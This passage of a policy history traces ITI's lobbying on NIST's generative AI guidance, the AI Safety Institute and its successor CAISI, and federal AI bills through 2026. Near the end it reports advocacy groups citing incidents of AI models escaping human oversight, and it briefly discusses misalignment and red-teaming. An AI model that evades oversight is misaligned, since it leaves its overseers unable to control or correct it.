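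ITI's proposal has a practical advantage, because a crosswalk can become outdated whenever either document changes. But NIST would lose some control, since participants from other countries could amend or reject its text. The process could also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't take part in standards bodies. ITI wanted bodies such as ISO/IEC and technical experts from industry and government to be "at the forefront" of developing standards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) urged NIST to also engage meaningfully with civil society, academia and affected communities. ITI's tie to INCITS also gives it an interest in this choice.

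ITI singled out ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, which was still under development when Strayer testified. ITI presented it as part of an "AI assurance ecosystem" and named it when asking NIST to align its generative AI guidance with international standards. Certification can show a customer that a supplier has a working process for managing risk, but it does not establish that a particular model is safe. ITI also wanted additional global standards that assessors could use to check specific requirements.

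ITI also wanted common definitions. The executive order used "dual-use foundation models", the EU's AI Act used "general purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the G7 countries used "advanced AI systems", all with slightly different meanings. ITI asked NIST to contribute to amendments that would add terms for generative AI to two ISO/IEC standards, and suggested that standards bodies also define red-teaming and synthetic content.

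ITI strongly encouraged NIST to put more resources into the joint ISO/IEC committee, so that NIST's participation matched its new responsibilities. It also said that visa delays could keep foreign experts away from standards meetings in the United States, and asked NIST to draw attention to the problem. NIST does not issue visas, so it could only press other parts of the government to act.

NIST (2024) explained in its call for comments that it drew on the responses to its RFI when it drafted the standards plan. NIST (2025) lists the final plan among the documents completed under the order.

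### The final Generative AI Profile

NIST released the draft profile in April 2024 and accepted comments until 2 June. It recorded a comment from ITI that day, but a web search does not find the text. ITI's requests can therefore be compared with the final profile only through its February letter. NIST approved the final profile on 25 July, a day before the order's deadline.

NIST gave the profile a broader scope than ITI had asked for. The profile covers twelve risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, including false statements that a model presents confidently, easier access to information about weapons, and large-scale disinformation. This broader scope fits ITI's observation that generative AI mostly intensifies existing risks.

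EPIC, by contrast, wanted NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF, because methods such as data minimisation, impact assessments and red-teaming work across technologies. NIST partly did so by organising its suggested actions under the AI RMF's existing subcategories and saying that the original framework still applies. EPIC also asked NIST to add the degradation of training data by synthetic content as a risk. NIST did not add it to its list of twelve, but one suggested action mentions "model collapse", a closely related problem in which models deteriorate after training on AI-generated material.

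NIST recognised ITI's distinction between developers and deployers in a general caveat that actions relevant to one may not be relevant to the other. The draft already had a similar caveat, but another trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association, complained that it seldom made clear which actions belonged to whom (SIIA, 2024). SIIA pointed out that a company using someone else's model could not document the original data sources. NIST's final profile still left organisations to determine which actions applied to them, so a developer and its customer could each assume that the other was responsible.

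Two of NIST's suggested actions closely resemble ITI's requests on transparency and audits. NIST advises organisations to document the origin of training data "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". It also recommends independent evaluations whose type and robustness are "proportional to the identified risks". ITI had asked for proportionate audits, but its letter emphasised internal audits, assessments and certifications. Other trade groups also pressed NIST on this subject, including BSA (2024), a software industry association, which wanted NIST to revise its recommendations on independent audits and tailor those on red-teaming to specific circumstances.

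NIST shared ITI's view that red-teaming has limits. It advised organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in decisions, and warned that laboratory tests may not predict effects in real conditions. NIST considered a wider range of participants than ITI did. ITI had said there was no mature group of outside AI red-teamers and suggested using employees from outside the development team, while NIST described exercises with experts, members of the public, or people working together with generative AI.

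The most direct evidence of ITI's influence is that NIST's reference list includes *Authenticating AI-Generated Content*, a paper on synthetic content that ITI had recommended in its February letter. The paper covers watermarks, records of a file's origin and history, metadata checks, and human review. ITI favoured combining these methods because each has weaknesses, and NIST likewise described several techniques for tracing content. EPIC was more doubtful, and warned that labels and watermarks are too limited at present to work well unless organisations take other measures too. ITI's call to combine methods partly meets that concern, but authentication does little for someone already harmed by a fake image.

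## What ITI wanted the AI Safety Institute to do

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month before NIST published its RFI on generative AI. ITI's reply could therefore influence the institute's work, but not the decision to create it. The institute's job was to test AI models and, like the rest of NIST, write voluntary guidance.

ITI's letter of February 2024 mentioned the institute in one sentence. Because parts of the AI RMF still lacked agreed standards, ITI called the institute's work "imperative to build upon the NIST AI RMF". It then asked for guidelines to help organisations set risk thresholds and determine their risk tolerance. NIST had declined to write criteria of that kind for version 1.0, so ITI was partly repeating an earlier request, this time to the institute.

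NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium the same month, with more than 200 member organisations. It named ITI in the first cohort, alongside SIIA, BSA and large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cohort also included banks, universities, a trade union body, EPIC, and research groups that study severe risks from AI, such as METR and Redwood Research. A large company can usually spare more staff for consortium work than a small charity can.

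### The letter of July 2024

ITI described the institute's purpose more fully when it asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Unless a statute established it, a later administration could close the institute or change its purpose without asking Congress.

On 29 July 2024, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for NIST. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports more than 45 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

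The signatories argued mainly that the institute would help businesses adopt AI. They said many companies saw AI's potential but had held back, partly because of concerns about risk. The institute would bring experts together to develop "voluntary standards that ultimately assist in de-risking adoption of AI technologies". The signatories expected this to matter most to businesses outside the technology industry, which often cannot design their own tests for an AI product. They also reminded Congress that NIST had no regulatory authority and a long record of working with companies. As an example, they cited the NIST Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool that some adopters had found useful for winning customers' trust.

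They supported the argument with a survey of small businesses, in which 52 per cent named issues such as data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50 per cent named uncertainty over regulation. The survey is only loosely related to the proposal. A shop owner can learn from a good test how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what the law will require next year. Privacy also depends heavily on legislation, as ITI implied by supporting a federal privacy law.

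The signatories also quoted praise for the institute from two members of its Consortium, ITI and SIIA. These quotations were therefore not independent evidence that the institute was working well.

### The letter of October 2024

ITI and ARI led a second letter on 21 October, this time to the leaders of both chambers. SIIA (2024) published the text, which had 66 signatories. Anthropic, Google, Intel and Cisco had joined since July. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, signed only the first letter.

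The new letter asked for an institute focused on research and development and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of the resilience and safety of AI systems. In July, the signatories had mentioned evaluation mainly as a subject of guidelines the institute was helping to write. Such guidelines help a company test its own model. If the institute does the testing, it needs access before release, expert staff and computing power, and the developer gets an outside opinion in time to fix problems.

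The institute's formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI may explain the change between the two letters. EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the agreements to August 2024, so by October the letter's signatories could ask Congress to support work that had already begun.

They did not ask Congress to make the tests compulsory. They also did not specify how long before release a developer should provide a model, or what should happen if the institute found something dangerous. These omissions probably made it easier for companies and safety groups to sign the same text. Companies could support expert testing without accepting a licence requirement, and safety groups could support it because the government would gain the skills to find dangerous capabilities and Congress could give the institute more power later.

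Several governments were establishing their own AI safety institutes, and signatories on both sides also warned that the United States might otherwise let others "write the rules for this powerful technology". This concern extended ITI's case for international standards. For safety groups, a strong American institute could also help spread better testing abroad.

### The two bills

The signatories named two bills, one in each chamber. S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, had three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, led by Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young. It would have formally authorised the institute within NIST and had it work with companies and federal agencies to develop guidelines, tests and standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability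 Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu and had the same broad purpose. ITI and its co-signatories wanted the chambers to agree on a final text that also provided the necessary resources.

By October 2024, committees in both chambers had approved their bills, but Congress passed neither before its term ended in January 2025. Members of that Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills, and none became law, according to a Brennan Center for Justice tracker cited in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026).

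ITI's campaign failed to secure a statute for the institute, despite support from both parties and nearly every large AI developer. The institute continued without one, so the next administration could decide its name and remit.

### The misuse guidance

While the bills were before Congress, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for comments on its first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1. MeriTalk described it as a 27-page document with seven approaches to keeping people from deliberately using a model to cause harm. Under the draft, a developer would work out who might misuse its model and how, plan safeguards, protect the model against theft and have red teams test it.

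ITI's own comments do not turn up in a web search, but ExecutiveGov reported their main points. ITI wanted the institute to:

- describe the roles, responsibilities and capabilities of the different companies in the AI value chain
- list the information organisations should disclose, and to whom
- write more technical guidance on red-teaming for dual-use foundation models.

ITI had already distinguished developers from deployers in February, and misuse is another reason to do so. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it in an app. The app company may be the first to notice that a customer is using the app to plan a fraud, but only the original developer can retrain the model. Guidance addressed only to the developer would leave out the app company's role in detecting misuse.

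ITI's disclosure request follows from its earlier warning that attackers could exploit published details. A list of recipients would help a company share sensitive findings safely, but it would also let the company withhold them from everyone else. The request therefore leaves open how much the public should learn.

Like ITI, the Center for AI Policy wanted the institute to clarify who should receive documentation. The center, an advocacy group that had signed both letters to Congress, made this request in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked for a roadmap showing when developers should carry out each practice. It praised the draft's risk thresholds, whistleblowing measures and safe harbors, which protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

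The center also wanted guidance on misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Rules against misuse cannot replace work on misalignment, because a model can be misaligned even if its developer blocks every criminal customer. The center acknowledged that the institute had deliberately limited the draft to misuse.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), filed on 9 September, went further on accountability, asking for "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" so that companies would faithfully adopt the practices. EPIC did not explicitly call for enforceable standards in that filing, and the institute could not have imposed them.

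ITI's Courtney Lang also used the word "accountability", saying that industry's feedback could help the guidance bolster it. ITI's proposals would clarify which company should do what, whereas EPIC was asking what would make companies carry out their duties. A clear division of duties helps enforcement, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an unassigned task. But a company can still neglect a duty it knows it has if there are no consequences.

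EPIC also objected that the draft left out bias and treated privacy too lightly. It argued that attackers can exploit both. An attacker might, for example, inject bias into a financial services model and disturb markets through its decisions. A membership inference attack can reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. EPIC wanted privacy and data vulnerabilities included in all seven of the draft's objectives.

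EPIC's argument is strong where someone deliberately exploits bias or private data, but weaker for ordinary discrimination, such as a hiring model that ranks women lower because of its training data. That is a serious harm, but nobody has misused the model, and the AI RMF already covers it. EPIC's privacy point also applies to safeguards against misuse, because some of them involve monitoring customers. The institute had suggested that a safeguard might still be viable even if it reduced users' privacy, so developers needed advice on how to weigh privacy against preventing misuse.

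### The second draft

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft still focused on the initial developer but also offered guidance for others in the supply chain. This brought the draft closer to ITI's request about roles, though ITI was not the only likely influence. The AI Alliance, which had also commented in September, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

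ITI was still asking for clearer roles a year later. In January 2026 comments on a draft NIST profile for using the Cybersecurity Framework with AI, it asked for "clearer differentiation between developers and deployers", as Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026) reported. It also told NIST that member companies struggled to work out how the agency's many documents fit together. The complaint is reasonable but awkward, because ITI had asked for several of those documents, including playbooks, crosswalks and further red-teaming guidance.

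### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

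CAISI remained within NIST and continued to write voluntary guidance and test models under agreements with developers. The administration put more emphasis on security threats, including those from foreign AI systems. NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI. In their 2024 letters, ITI and ARI had presented the institute as a meeting place for a much wider group than industry.

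ITI welcomed the change. It said the continued emphasis on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security, and Lang urged the administration to work with Congress to give CAISI and NIST enough resources, CIO Dive reported. Resources were a concern because the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget and important staff had left. ARI was also positive. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

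Later testing supports that reading. In September 2025, NIST reported that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and that both companies had described improvements they made as a result. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed voluntary testing agreements, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute thus kept the function that ITI and its partners asked for in October 2024, but it still depended on companies' consent.

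In June 2026, Flynn asked Congress to "codify and increase funding for" CAISI. He praised its work on assessing frontier models and developing AI security standards, and presented the request as a way to build on President Trump's new order on voluntary early access to models. Since July 2024, ITI's main argument had shifted from helping cautious businesses adopt AI to dealing with models that can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Flynn did not suggest a budget for CAISI, although in the same testimony he backed a $215 million increase for the bureau that administers export controls.

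However, developers could not always easily refuse the government's requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that, that same month, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A statute could have limited such interventions by setting out when the government may act and how a company can appeal. ITI's request to put CAISI into law would not have done so by itself, because a law that only authorises testing does not set rules for release.

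### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Obernolte, who had sponsored the House bill in 2024, and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office described it as a bipartisan federal framework in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It included text from a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

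This was close to what ITI had wanted in 2024, with funding added. But the draft would also override some state laws on AI developers, so supporting it meant supporting more than CAISI. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that ITI's president, Jason Oxman, described the draft as a way to "win the AI race", and that the Alliance for Secure AI objected to overriding state safeguards.

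In October 2025, ITI asked the White House to work with Congress on a single, risk-based federal AI standard that would replace state rules. *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025) reported ITI's complaint that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Differences between states add work for companies, as differences between countries do. But if the federal standard is weaker than the state laws it replaces, the public will have less protection, even though companies will have simpler rules.

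Obernolte and others introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version would require large developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

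By then the 2024 coalition had split over the powers it had left undefined. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", set by the government rather than by AI companies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further than Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR AI and Public Knowledge, which had signed the October 2024 letter, also signed this one, but ITI did not. The groups argued that recent incidents of models escaping human oversight showed that voluntary transparency was inadequate.

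At least one ITI member supports compulsory testing. OpenAI, which Flynn named as a member, proposed in June 2026 that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, longform.social reported. It did not want CAISI to have the power to approve or block them. Under the proposal, developers could no longer decline the test, which would settle one of the questions left open in October 2024. They could still release a model that had done badly, but would find it harder to claim that they had not known of the danger.

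By December, Congress was considering stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so all three conflict with ITI's request for one federal standard. A web search found no public ITI position on any of them.

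On 7 December, ITI (2026) released its own federal framework for frontier AI safety, timed for the incoming Congress. It presented the framework as the technology industry's proposal for "a unified regulatory approach". By contrast, in July 2024 it had recommended NIST's institute to Congress partly because NIST could not regulate.
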